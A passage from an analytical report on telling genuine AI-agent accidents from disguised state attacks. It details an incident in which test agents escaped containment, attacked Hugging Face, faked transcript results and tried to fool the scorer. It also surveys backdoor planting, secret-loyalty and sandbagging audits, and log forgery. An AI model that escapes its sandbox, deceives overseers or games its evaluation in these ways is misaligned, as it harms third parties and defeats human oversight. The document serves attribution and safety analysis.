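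Repeat runs can't rule out that someone gave an order on the day, but they can show that an accident was likely to happen sooner or later, which should change the odds the analysts start from. They are also difficult to arrange, because state A has the agent, the victim has the plans of the hospital's network, and neither would want to share what it has.

### What officials wrote to each other

Internal messages come closest to direct evidence of what officials wanted. After a genuine accident, the unit's first messages should show people asking what the agent did and who approved it. If the accident was a disguised decision, some messages from before the crossing may discuss hospitals, and someone may have drafted the foreign ministry's explanation in advance. An invited accident might leave only hints, such as a commander telling the unit it didn't need to ask him every time.

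The messages have to come from the unit, because the foreign ministry may know only what the unit told it. The victim is unlikely to see any of them unless its intelligence service intercepts them or someone in state A leaks them, so finding nothing is weak evidence of an accident. If the victim's intelligence service would have picked up a real order a quarter of the time, it would find nothing in 75 per cent of disguised decisions and in all accidents. The ratio of 0.75 would move the odds in the worked example from 6:4 to 4.5:4, and the probability of a decision from 60 per cent to 53. The change would be smaller if the officials had expected someone to be listening.

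### Records that a vendor holds

When a state rents an AI model, some of this evidence stays with the company that runs it, which can record the model's inputs and outputs, the time, and the customer's account. But neither the company nor the victim can easily tell which of the company's many sessions was responsible, because the victim sees only the attack and the company sees only the model's part in it.

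Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to connect an agent to the account behind it. While the agent is still active, an authorised body such as the police puts a distinctive marker where the agent will read it, for instance an invented reference number in a file. The body then asks the vendor to find the account by searching its logs from a narrow period for that marker.

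An operator could try to avoid detection by using a program that rewrites everything before the model sees it, which would destroy a reference number. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues instead mark the material with a combination of ordinary properties, such as a page's purpose, layout and style. These survive paraphrasing, and removing them also removes information the agent needs for its work.

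Tests of the idea used synthetic conversations, web pages and an agent that solved hacking puzzles. With five properties hidden in each case, the search found 96.4 per cent of the marked hacking sessions and wrongly matched 3.6 per cent of unmarked ones, so a match was about 27 times more probable if the session was the right one. That likelihood ratio is far higher than any in the hospital example, but the starting odds are far worse. If 1,000 sessions were active at the time, about 36 wrong ones would match as well, and a single match would have less than a 3 per cent chance of being the right one. The vendor would need other details to narrow the list, or a second search with new marks.

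The false-match figure for hacking is approximate because it comes from only 150 unmarked sessions. An opponent who knew the full list of possible properties could also evade the search better than one who only paraphrased. Rewriting every listed property cut the search's detection rate to 71.4 per cent for marked hacking sessions and 19.2 per cent for marked conversations.

The method identifies an account but not why its owner acted. State A has already admitted that the agent was its own, so confirming that would add little. But the same search would lead to the vendor's copy of the instructions, which state A couldn't edit afterwards. It could also show that the session belonged to someone else's account, which would support a claim that an outsider was involved.

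These advantages disappear if the unit runs a model on its own computers or has the vendor's cooperation. Chocron and colleagues exclude both situations, but at least one would probably apply to a military cyber unit. The method also has to start while the agent is still reading the victim's files, so it can't help a hospital whose network is already down.

### Who holds the evidence

Nobody appears to have tested any of these methods on a state's disguised decision. Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that they knew of no confirmed case of an AI carrying out an attack by itself, and that there was no established method for telling a misaligned system from one a person had taken over. The break-in at Hugging Face a month later gave investigators a real attack by AI agents to study, but no government was using it as cover. For now, anyone judging state A's claim would have to estimate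 the ratios instead of looking them up.

The table lists what each kind of evidence would probably show. An invited accident would mostly look like a genuine one, except that the permission records would show people loosening the limits beforehand.

| Type of evidence | What an accident would show | What a decision would show | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Little gain, or a loss such as the end of a useful spying operation | A gain that officials already wanted | The victim, from earlier intelligence |
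| Fit with earlier aims | A target typical of the networks where the unit's agents worked | A target that stands out from those networks and matches a known aim | The victim knows the aims; state A knows where its agents worked |
| Timing | No more than a chance link to other events | A date on which the damage was especially useful | Anyone |
| Resources | Tools and passwords that the agent found or made during its run | Tools or passwords that someone prepared for this target | The victim and security companies |
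| Effort and goal | Damage that serves no purpose | Precise damage that stops when it has served its purpose | The victim |
| Conduct after discovery | Quick attempts to stop the agent and help with repairs | Delay while the damage is still useful | The victim sees the results; state A knows who did what |
| Instructions | A harmless task with sensible limits | A target or effect, perhaps split into harmless-looking tasks | State A, and the vendor if it rents the model |
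| Logs | Unbroken steps that match the victim's records | Gaps, or a person's command at the decisive moment | State A, and partly the vendor |
| Reasoning text | Steps that lead from the task to unplanned damage | Damage as the goal from the start | State A, and sometimes the vendor |
| Permissions | Access that the task needed, or that the agent gave itself | Access that only an attack would need | State A |
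| Training history | The same fault in earlier tests or in other organisations | Practice against similar targets | State A and the model's developer |
| Repeat runs | The same behaviour without an order | The behaviour only when someone orders it | Nobody alone: state A has the agent, the victim has the network |
| Officials' messages | Surprise, followed by questions | Planning, or an excuse drafted in advance | State A, and perhaps the victim's intelligence service |

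## How was the claim checked after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and said it had not intended this. The claim came from a company rather than a state, and the break-in crossed no red line between states. But outsiders read the agents' instructions, reasoning text and actions, which makes this the best-documented test so far of the claim that an AI acted without orders.

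### From the attack to the admission

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can turn a known weakness in a piece of software into a working attack. Each agent had to retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it has broken into its assigned program. OpenAI had meant to seal the agents off from the internet. It had also switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, because it wanted to measure their full ability. OpenAI's technical report gives the main dates:

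- 7 July: OpenAI resumed its hacking tests after a short pause.
- 11 to 13 July: agents broke into Hugging Face and copied private code and data.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it.
- 17 July: OpenAI, which is a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its own data.
- 19 July: an alert led OpenAI to agents that were attacking its own infrastructure.
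- 20 July: OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with the break-in.
- 21 July: OpenAI admitted publicly that its agents were involved.

In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls the discovery about the credentials his favourite detail, and it was also good evidence. Hugging Face added that its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account, so each company held records that matched the other's. The call on 17 July is also consistent with honest ignorance, though a guilty company could make the same call to find out what the victim knew.

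OpenAI (2026) updated its admission on 29 July to say that two outside groups would assess what the agents had done: METR, which tests the abilities and behaviour of AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. OpenAI gave a talk about the incident at a security conference on 5 August. Its own report and the outside one both came out on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended.

### What the investigators could see

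OpenAI investigated itself with help from outside lawyers and the security company CrowdStrike, and had access to all its own records and staff. Its report is 37 pages long and the outside report is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The outside investigation grew out of an idea METR was already promoting. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted AI companies to log such incidents and examine the agents' "motives" in the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. Two people from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood did the work at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their work in unusual detail.

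They planned to stay two days but worked there for six, over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about 400,000 dollars, to analyse the records. Those records included more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their reasoning text.

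On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, found with a simple search, of agents that used the main message board during the incident. The later set is much better evidence because a fixed search rule gives a suspect less room to leave out damaging records.

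They also checked the set for gaps by looking for the agent that had written each of 100 randomly chosen messages. They concluded that agents in their records accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. This check also helps show whether a person was secretly directing the attack, because orders that a person posted on the board would have matched no agent, though one or two could have gone unnoticed.

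OpenAI limited the investigation in several ways. It set the period covered as 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. They could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the safeguards were adequate, or how well OpenAI had investigated. They also could not run the main model again, because OpenAI had taken the sensible precaution of deactivating and encrypting it.

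OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but it stands by its findings.

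The investigators had only OpenAI's word that it had not redacted the transcripts, that it had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, and that they were missing no critical steps from the days between 26 June and 6 July. They noticed no redactions, but most transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity, partly because of technical resets, and some seemed to end early. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

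Their seven questions covered the models, the prompts, the agents' actions and reasoning, and whether the agents had cooperated or concealed anything. None covered what people at OpenAI had known or wanted. The investigation could therefore look for an order in the agents' instructions, but it couldn't establish whether someone had foreseen the attack and let it happen.

### What the agents were trying to do

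An agent's motive here means the goal it states in its reasoning text and pursues in its actions. About 1,200 agents used the message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR traces this to a fault in the test. Many of the tasks were impossible, because the specified weakness in the program could not yield the flag. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found each other while doing so.

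Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, which gave them a way to cheat on the whole test. But they had also read the paper describing the test, and in their reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. They spent the next days looking for ways to fool it, and searched Hugging Face for records of earlier tests that might reveal how the scoring worked.

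OpenAI had never set up that check. The agents could have submitted their flags and passed, so the attack was useless even for cheating. Because it served nobody's purpose, it is hard to explain as something anyone planned.

The investigators had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 had expressed interest in the scoring program and 89 in task solutions or records from private datasets. It judged that the main motive was understanding the scoring for around 60 per cent of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR had no time to check these classifications closely, and thinks the two motives are often hard to separate.

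OpenAI writes that the agents tried to cheat by finding the solutions online, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to understand the scoring rather than steal answers. This disagreement hardly affects the accident claim, since either way the agents were trying to pass a test. Hugging Face's account broadly agrees. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its technical report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do, according to Fortune (2026).

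The best evidence is which agents used the message board, and it doesn't depend on reading their reasoning. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. A person steering agents towards Hugging Face would have had no reason to choose the ones with unsolved tasks. The figures are OpenAI's own, but they fit what METR found in the transcripts.

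The reasoning text also suggests that the agents had not mistaken the attack for part of their assignment. In the sample the investigators checked, no agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was intended. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Another refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Across all the transcripts, between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

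### How far the records can be trusted

The agents had tampered with the evidence. They expected the scoring program to read their transcripts, so they developed ways to appear to run one command while running another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained faked results. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, and it saw no agent succeed in rewriting existing parts of its transcript. But agents gained control of more of OpenAI's systems before staff copied the message board on 20 July, so METR could not rule out later changes.

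State A could therefore blame its agent for a suspicious gap in the log, and might be right.

The investigators' heavy reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol was a weakness of the analysis. They used the model because the transcripts, which often ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of words that models process), were too long for three people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two OpenAI models that had taken part in the attack. It made up about 5 per cent of the attackers, and an unreleased research model made up the rest. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case its summary did not make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under a misleading description.

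METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis. Faults in the analysis may have made the agents' conduct look more innocent than it was. Those faults are less likely to have hidden a human order, because the investigators could check the agents' original instructions fairly easily.

### Who decided what

People have described the incident in seemingly contradictory ways. Critics such as Hannes Cools, quoted earlier, object that people chose to switch off safeguards and that the agents were following a prompt to attack. Others call the attack almost entirely self-directed. OpenAI's report describes it as the first known case of a group of agents "acting offensively without authorization".

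These descriptions are about different decisions. OpenAI's staff decided to test hacking, removed the filters, and let some agents run for days. They had also trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. But they had told each agent to attack one particular program through one particular weakness, and warned it that any other route would fail. The agents were following a prompt to attack, but Hugging Face was not their assigned target. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says both that the models were working under "reduced safeguards" and that their actions went against the goals of their tasks.

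Experimental evidence supports the critics. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model attacks outside infrastructure while taking ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. METR also thinks the missing filters would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions. Human choices about the settings were therefore among the causes.

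OpenAI had to switch off the filters to measure a model's full hacking ability, but it was careless to trust the barriers around the test after they had already failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

According to OpenAI's own report, in May agents began leaving each other messages in a shared internal service, and a team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of the service. They shut the service down, made repairs and resumed testing two days later. By 8 July the agents had a new message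 board.

Training had also rewarded some of this behaviour. In one training task, an agent obtained the program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that produced the main model. It concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The evidence that the agents chose their own target counts strongly against the idea that people at OpenAI decided on the break-in and blamed the agents. It doesn't show that OpenAI took reasonable care. Together with the critics' evidence on that question, it fits an accident that carelessness made possible.

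An invited accident is unlikely, because OpenAI had no visible use for Hugging Face's private data. Days before the attack, OpenAI's staff shut down the compromised service, withdrew the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker, which they would hardly have done if they wanted a break-in. They may have accepted some risk to keep testing, but that is different from wanting the agents to attack another company.

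This judgement relies on OpenAI's account of the warnings, which the outside investigators did not check. The account is fairly credible because it embarrasses the company. A company hiding something worse might also admit carelessness, but nothing in the two reports points to anything worse.

### If a military had made the claim

Suppose a state's cyber unit had the same history as OpenAI. Its agents broke out of a test in May, staff let a suspicious run continue in June, and the unit repaired the damage and restarted the agents in July. Four days later the agents were inside a rival's network. Their transcripts could be identical to those of OpenAI's agents, including the impossible tasks, and the rival would still have good reason to suspect that the unit had let the accident happen on purpose, because the unit wanted access to that network. Investigators would need to know who saw the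 warnings and why they restarted the agents. METR's terms excluded almost all of this.

A victim state would also find it harder to share evidence than Hugging Face did. Hugging Face announced the break-in three days after cutting the agents off, and told OpenAI which credentials it had replaced. METR could also check the transcripts against Hugging Face's records, and both showed the agents losing access on 13 July. A government whose hospital had been disabled would hesitate to share such details with state A, because they would reveal which traces its investigators could find. If the agents had entered a secret military network, the victim might not admit that anything had happened.

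State A would be unlikely to let three outsiders read its agents' transcripts. OpenAI's deletions mostly protected commercial secrets that METR didn't need, such as how much computing power the agents could use. But a cyber unit's secrets are what investigators would most need to see. State A might let an ally read the transcripts, but the ally would have more reason than METR to worry about being invited back.

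The biggest difference from state A's case is that OpenAI had no apparent reason to attack Hugging Face. METR could therefore reasonably rely on OpenAI's assurances that it had not redacted the transcripts and that the investigators were missing no critical steps from the days before 6 July. Investigators would have to test the same assurances from state A. METR's method could have detected an instruction to attack Hugging Face in the agents' prompts, but it had little chance of detecting a decision made before the agents started, such as setting them a task because the answer lay on a rival's server.

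## Could a state stage a convincing AI accident?

A government that wanted to attack the hospital and blame its agent could order the attack and alter the records afterwards. It could also train the agent months in advance to misbehave on a hidden signal, or loosen the agent's limits, give it a task near the hospital and wait. The last plan needs no forgery, and an inquiry like METR's would probably miss it.

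### Altering the record

Suppose an officer typed the command that shut down the network, and the unit then rewrote its log to make it look as if the agent had issued the command. The new log has to agree with the hospital's records of those hours and, if the unit rented its model, with the vendor's. It may also have to agree with intercepts that the victim's intelligence service holds and state A doesn't know about.

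To expose someone who had altered the unit's log, an inspector would need a copy that left the unit's control before anyone had a reason to change it, or a log in a format that reveals later changes. Without either, the inspector would need the operating system's separate records and the freedom to choose which hours to compare.

The forger could blame a false entry on the agent, since OpenAI's agents had faked some of their own results. That excuse wouldn't explain an entry that changed after the unit had shut the agent down.

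Forging a log is also riskier than withholding it. In the earlier worked example, the odds of a disguised decision stood at 3:4 before state A refused to share its logs, and the refusal raised them to 6:4, or 60 per cent. A forged log that nobody faults might leave them at 3:4, or 43 per cent. But if inspectors catch the forgery, and judge that a government hiding an order is 20 times as likely to forge a log as an honest unit hiding its spying tools, the odds rise to 60:4, or 94 per cent. On these invented figures, forging leaves state A under less suspicion on average than refusing only if the forgery goes undetected more than about two times in three.

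### Training an agent to misbehave

State A would not need to falsify the records if the agent really did attack without an order. This would require what researchers call a backdoor, which makes a model behave normally until its input contains a particular signal, such as a phrase or a subject, and then do what its trainer chose. The log would accurately show that the agent was given a mapping task and attacked the hospital.

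An inspector would need the exact copy of the model that ran, and preferably its training data and a similar model known to be clean. Even those might not be enough. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) points out that a dormant rule can also sit in an agent's stored memory, a plugin or a configuration file, so an inspector who received only the model could clear it and miss the rule. A clean model that an outsider hijacks during the incident can leave the same record of actions, and each origin requires different forensic evidence.

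### How well researchers find planted behaviour

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether people could find a hidden objective in a language model. One team trained the model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and not to reveal this objective. Four other teams searched for the objective without knowing what it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, adds that success relied heavily on samples of the training data. The fourth team, which had no access to the data, failed.

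Sheshadri and colleagues then built 56 models for the same kind of search. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and had learned not to confess. An AI investigator talked to each model and then made ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58 per cent.

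Some behaviours were much easier to find than others. The basic investigator spotted a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a planted habit of deferring to users in only 17. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on models trained in one way, but hardly helped with models trained in some other ways.

State A would want something narrower, closer to the behaviour described in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026). The models in that study were trained to encourage violence or sabotage that would help one particular politician, but only if the user already held extreme views. Question-and-answer tests never exposed this unless the testers knew whom the model served, and even then no technique worked in more than 17 per cent of attempts. Looking through the training data worked better. When one in eight training examples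 was planted, five of the seven that an AI monitor rated most alarming were planted.

Unlike those testers, the victim would know what the agent did and who benefited. It wouldn't know the signal, though, and state A would hold the training data.

Inspectors can also wrongly accuse an honest state. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the British AI Security Institute and its partners tested whether searchers could tell which models were sandbagging, or hiding their abilities in a test. Another team had prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three harmless ones with odd habits such as overusing double negatives. After 160 hours, the searchers had classified one model correctly and wrongly accused all three harmless ones. When they could also retrain the models, they got two right. Retraining on a single correct example made the sandbagging models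 perform fully, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

Later work in 2026 is more encouraging for inspectors who can see inside the model. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. Those prompts don't contain the signal, so the clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models diverge on prompts near the signal. The inspector then reads the prompts where they diverge most.

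Haselhorst and colleagues tested models with hidden behaviours, including one that quoted Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans. They sorted their test prompts into 518 groups of ten and ranked the groups by how far the model's responses diverged from those of a second model. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.01, the top ten groups scored 0.74. They scored 0.34 for a model that reacted only to one exact marker. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the signals that triggered the hidden behaviour, reasoning that any large collection would contain some, but this may make the method look more effective than it is. They also tried training a model to evade the method, and could suppress the warning only by weakening the hidden behaviour.

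*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) reports success on seven out of seven models. The researchers had screened 13 and dropped the six that didn't show their planted behaviour clearly enough, so the result covers only the easier cases. Matsuoka describes a Microsoft scanner that flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones, though it may miss signals that depend on context. With only 13 clean models tested, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 20 per cent. A positive result would then multiply the odds that the behaviour was planted by only about four.

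Testing also has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can give a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic problems are hard, and if the tester can see the whole model, it covers only particular training methods.

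Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that this protection disappears if the signal enters training only through the labels on examples. Any signal that can be planted this way can also be learned by an inspector who reruns the training procedure with as many labelled examples as the trainer had. But a state that trains its own agent can alter the model or the randomness of its training directly, which the proof doesn't cover. The inspector also needs many examples of the agent reacting and not reacting, and the victim may have only one, the hospital case.

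None of these studies planted an attack on a network, and most used fairly small models that anyone can download. State A would also decide how much access an inspector gets. The studies suggest that an inspector with the model, its data and a clean comparison would have a fair chance of finding a backdoor, while one who could only question the agent would have a poor chance.

### Why staging is hard

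The first argument against worrying too much about staged accidents is that several people would have to keep the secret. To plant a backdoor, the unit needs people to train the model, choose the signal and send it, and the testers must either know about the plan or fail to notice the backdoor. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing the secret in any year. Thirty people would have a 22 per cent chance of keeping it for five years, and five people would have a 78 per cent chance. Real conspirators aren't independent, since they watch each other and share the same loyalties, but a single dismissed officer with a grievance can be enough to reveal a secret, as India's air force found when Sharma took it to court.

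AI reduces the number of people an operation needs, as the GTG-1002 campaign showed. But a unit that wants to leave no records with an AI company has to build its own model, which takes more people.

The agent must also misbehave when the state wants it to. Lamerton and Roger's three main models showed their loyalty in about 70 per cent of the new conversations written to test them, but in only 40 to 50 per cent when an automated tester led the conversation. A commander who needs the hospital down on a particular night would want a more reliable agent, which Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker could produce.

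The agent must also not misbehave earlier. For comparison, Lamerton and Roger planted a simple backdoor that responded to a fixed sentence. The sentence soon triggered it every time, but at one stage of training up to 21 per cent of other inputs did too, and after much longer training 1 per cent still did. An agent with a 1 per cent rate would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one premature attack over 300 mapping tasks. An early misfire in some unimportant network would make the later accident claim more believable by giving the agent a history of misfiring, but it would also lead the unit's own safety staff to investigate.

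Repeat runs also make an accident harder to fake. A genuine fault tends to recur at some rate under ordinary conditions, but a backdoor stays inactive without its signal. If investigators ran the agent 1,000 times in a copy of the hospital's network, a fault that occurs once in 200 runs would almost certainly appear, while a backdoor probably would not. If the copied network happened to include the signal, the agent would attack nearly every time, and investigators could find the signal by removing one feature after another until the attacks stopped. Neither result would look like an accident. State A could hand over a clean copy of the model instead, but that copy wouldn't reproduce the attack either, and other users of the same model could test their own copies.

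Finally, planting a backdoor takes months of instructions, budgets and reports that a foreign intelligence service might read. State A can't know what the other side has collected, and the victim may stay silent until the ministry has committed itself to a story.

These difficulties don't make staging impossible, but they make it a poor choice for a government that has an easier one.

### The accident that needs no forgery

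An invited accident would pass every test described so far. The log is authentic, and it contains no order because nobody gave one. The model has no backdoor, so the research on detecting backdoors doesn't apply. Repeat runs would support the ministry's account, because the agent does sometimes disable networks. The commander who loosened the limits may be the only person who knows why, and he need not tell anyone.

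In KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, Georgetown University cybersecurity researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer compared the OpenAI test behind the Hugging Face incident to telling a student to do bad things, locking him in a room and leaving for the weekend. OpenAI seems to have trusted that its containment would hold. An official who invites an accident would know that the containment is flawed and choose the test environment for the systems an AI could reach from it.

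Inspectors therefore have to look at what officials knew and chose before the agent started. Some of that knowledge is now public. Live Science reports that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after tests found that it didn't reliably stay within its task or ask for authorisation, and that agents bypassing controls or otherwise misbehaving had affected dozens of outside parties. A unit that used a model with a known fault like this could hardly claim it had no warning. A commander can avoid private warnings by not running tests, but inspectors would then ask why he had tested his other systems.

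Such an inquiry might find the following, again with invented numbers. In March, state A's unit tests its agent on 2,000 practice networks, letting it act without human approval, and it disables ten of them, or one in 200. In April, the commander stops requiring approval for work in the victim's networks because approving each task takes an operator ten minutes. In June, after 300 tasks, the hospital's network goes down.

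Without approval, the chance of at least one disabled network in 300 tasks was 78 per cent. With approval, it was about 1.5 per cent, assuming operators would have caught 99 in 100 bad runs. The rule change saved 50 hours of staff time, but the commander could expect it to lead to an average of one and a half disabled networks. Someone who dreaded an attack on a hospital would not have made the change if he understood those odds.

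Inspectors would first ask whether the commander did understand it. They would need the March report, a list of who opened it and any objections from his staff. They would also want to know what rules the unit followed elsewhere. If the unit still required approval whenever its agents tested the defences of state A's own hospitals, that would suggest the commander knew what the rule was for.

Suppose the analysts start by thinking carelessness and an invited accident equally likely. They estimate that 80 per cent of commanders inviting an accident would have read the report, against 20 per cent of careless ones, which makes the odds of an invited accident 4:1. They also estimate that 90 per cent of the inviting commanders would keep the rule at home, against 30 per cent of the careless ones. Multiplying the 4:1 odds by this second ratio, which is three, would give 12:1, or a probability of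 about 92 per cent.

But a commander who had read the report would want to protect his own country's hospitals first, whatever he felt about foreign ones. If 80 per cent of the careless commanders who had read it would keep the rule at home, the second fact adds little evidence, and the odds are 4.5:1, a probability of 82 per cent.

The remaining doubt is mostly about a commander who understood the risk to the hospital and didn't much care whether it was attacked. The permission records and the test report would look the same for him as for a commander who hoped for the attack, but their reactions to a first accident might differ. If the agent had already knocked out a small clinic in May, an indifferent commander would have some reason to restore the rule, if only to avoid trouble, while a commander who welcomed the result would leave things as they were.

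American lawyers have begun to debate the same kind of conduct by companies. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) says that disabling safeguards on a highly capable model in an environment connected to outside networks makes a plausible case for recklessness under US computer-crime law. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), describes a stricter standard, under which the people involved would have to be "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and go ahead anyway. He doubts that a criminal case over the OpenAI attack would succeed. State A's commander, at 78 per cent, might meet the first standard but not the second.

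The victim is not a criminal court, so it can choose the lower standard for its own response. It then needs to establish only what the commander knew and which precautions he dropped, not that he hoped for the attack. This standard would also catch some officials who were merely callous, though that may not be a great injustice.

State A still holds the March report and the rules for its other operations, but outsiders can look at where its accidents happen. If half of the unit's tasks were in rival networks and half in friendly ones, and all four of its known accidents hit rivals, the probability of that happening by chance would be one in 16. To use this test, the victims would have to know where the unit's agents had been working and wait for a fourth accident.

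## What can be done when the evidence is inconclusive?

In the worked example, the victim's analysts estimate a 60 per cent chance that officials in state A chose the attack, and they may never be more confident than that. The victim's ministers still have to respond. They could hold state A fully responsible whatever the cause, presume that officials chose the attack unless state A opens its records, scale the response to the probability that officials chose it, or accept that it was an accident and ask state A to repair the harm.

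The earlier figures make it easier to compare these policies. State A gains 3 from the attack, loses 10 from the response to a deliberate attack, and loses 1 from the response to an attack accepted as an accident. Suppose also that it loses nothing by making the claim.

### Holding state A answerable whatever the cause

Under the first policy, the victim imposes the full 10 regardless of intent. It has to prove only whose agent carried out the intrusion, which state A has admitted. Claiming that the AI acted on its own no longer helps state A, and governments have a strong reason to test their agents and keep a person in charge of each intrusion. The policy therefore deters carelessness and invited accidents as well as disguised decisions.

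The excuse that an AI acted on its own is weakest where states have agreed to keep AI out of an activity altogether. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. If an AI system launched a nuclear missile, a state that said nobody had ordered the launch would be admitting that it broke the agreement, so the claim could hardly excuse it.

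Part of the policy may already be law, since state A would often owe reparation for the hospital whether or not anyone gave the order. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* argues more narrowly that AI agents' actions "are not directly attributable to a state" and that responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harms. That view fits a company's agent better than one a military unit sent into a foreign network. But reparation only covers the damage, while the 10 also includes punishment, such as sanctions.

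The main objection is that punishing honest admissions severely gives governments a reason to hide their accidents. Suppose state A's agent did act alone, and investigators have a 50 per cent chance of tracing it. State A then faces an average penalty of 5 if it stays silent and a penalty of 10 if it admits the accident. It will stay silent, and the hospital's technicians won't learn which machines the agent altered.

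The victim can avoid this by imposing a smaller penalty for a crossing that a state discloses promptly. If that penalty is 4, state A will report a genuine accident, because staying silent would expose it to a penalty of 5. A government that planned the attack and meant to call it an accident would lose 4 to gain 3, so it would not attack the hospital. Any penalty between 3 and 5 has both effects, even if the victim doesn't believe the accident claim. If the attack were worth 6, no penalty for disclosed crossings could do both, but state A could then gain by attacking and saying nothing.

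American aviation has a similar scheme for pilots. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA normally avoids a fine or suspension. The ten days start when the pilot learned, or should have learned, of the violation.

A rule for states would need the same wording. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the Medicare break-in, and a military unit could stay ignorant for longer by never checking its agents' work. A disclosure would also have to come before the victim traced the agent, which rules out admissions like those India and China made about the missile and the balloon.

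### Presuming a decision unless state A opens its records

The second policy pressures the government that has the evidence to share it. If state A shows its logs, permission records and test reports to inspectors and they support its story, it faces the milder response. If it refuses, the victim treats the attack as deliberate. Britain's ultimatum over the Salisbury poisoning worked roughly this way, but it gave Russia only a day to answer.

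*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes treaty wording that reverses the burden of proof over responsibility, though not over intent. A state that authorises an autonomous cyber system would be responsible for harm the system does within its authorisation, even if no person chose the target. To avoid responsibility, the state would have to show that the system was under enough human control at deployment and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits.

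One measure of human control is a score between 0 and 1. It is a weighted average of how well the state understands the system, can predict it, can override it and can audit it afterwards, and how much time the state has to intervene. A state gets full marks for auditing only if it logs every action and lets a body outside the unit review the logs.

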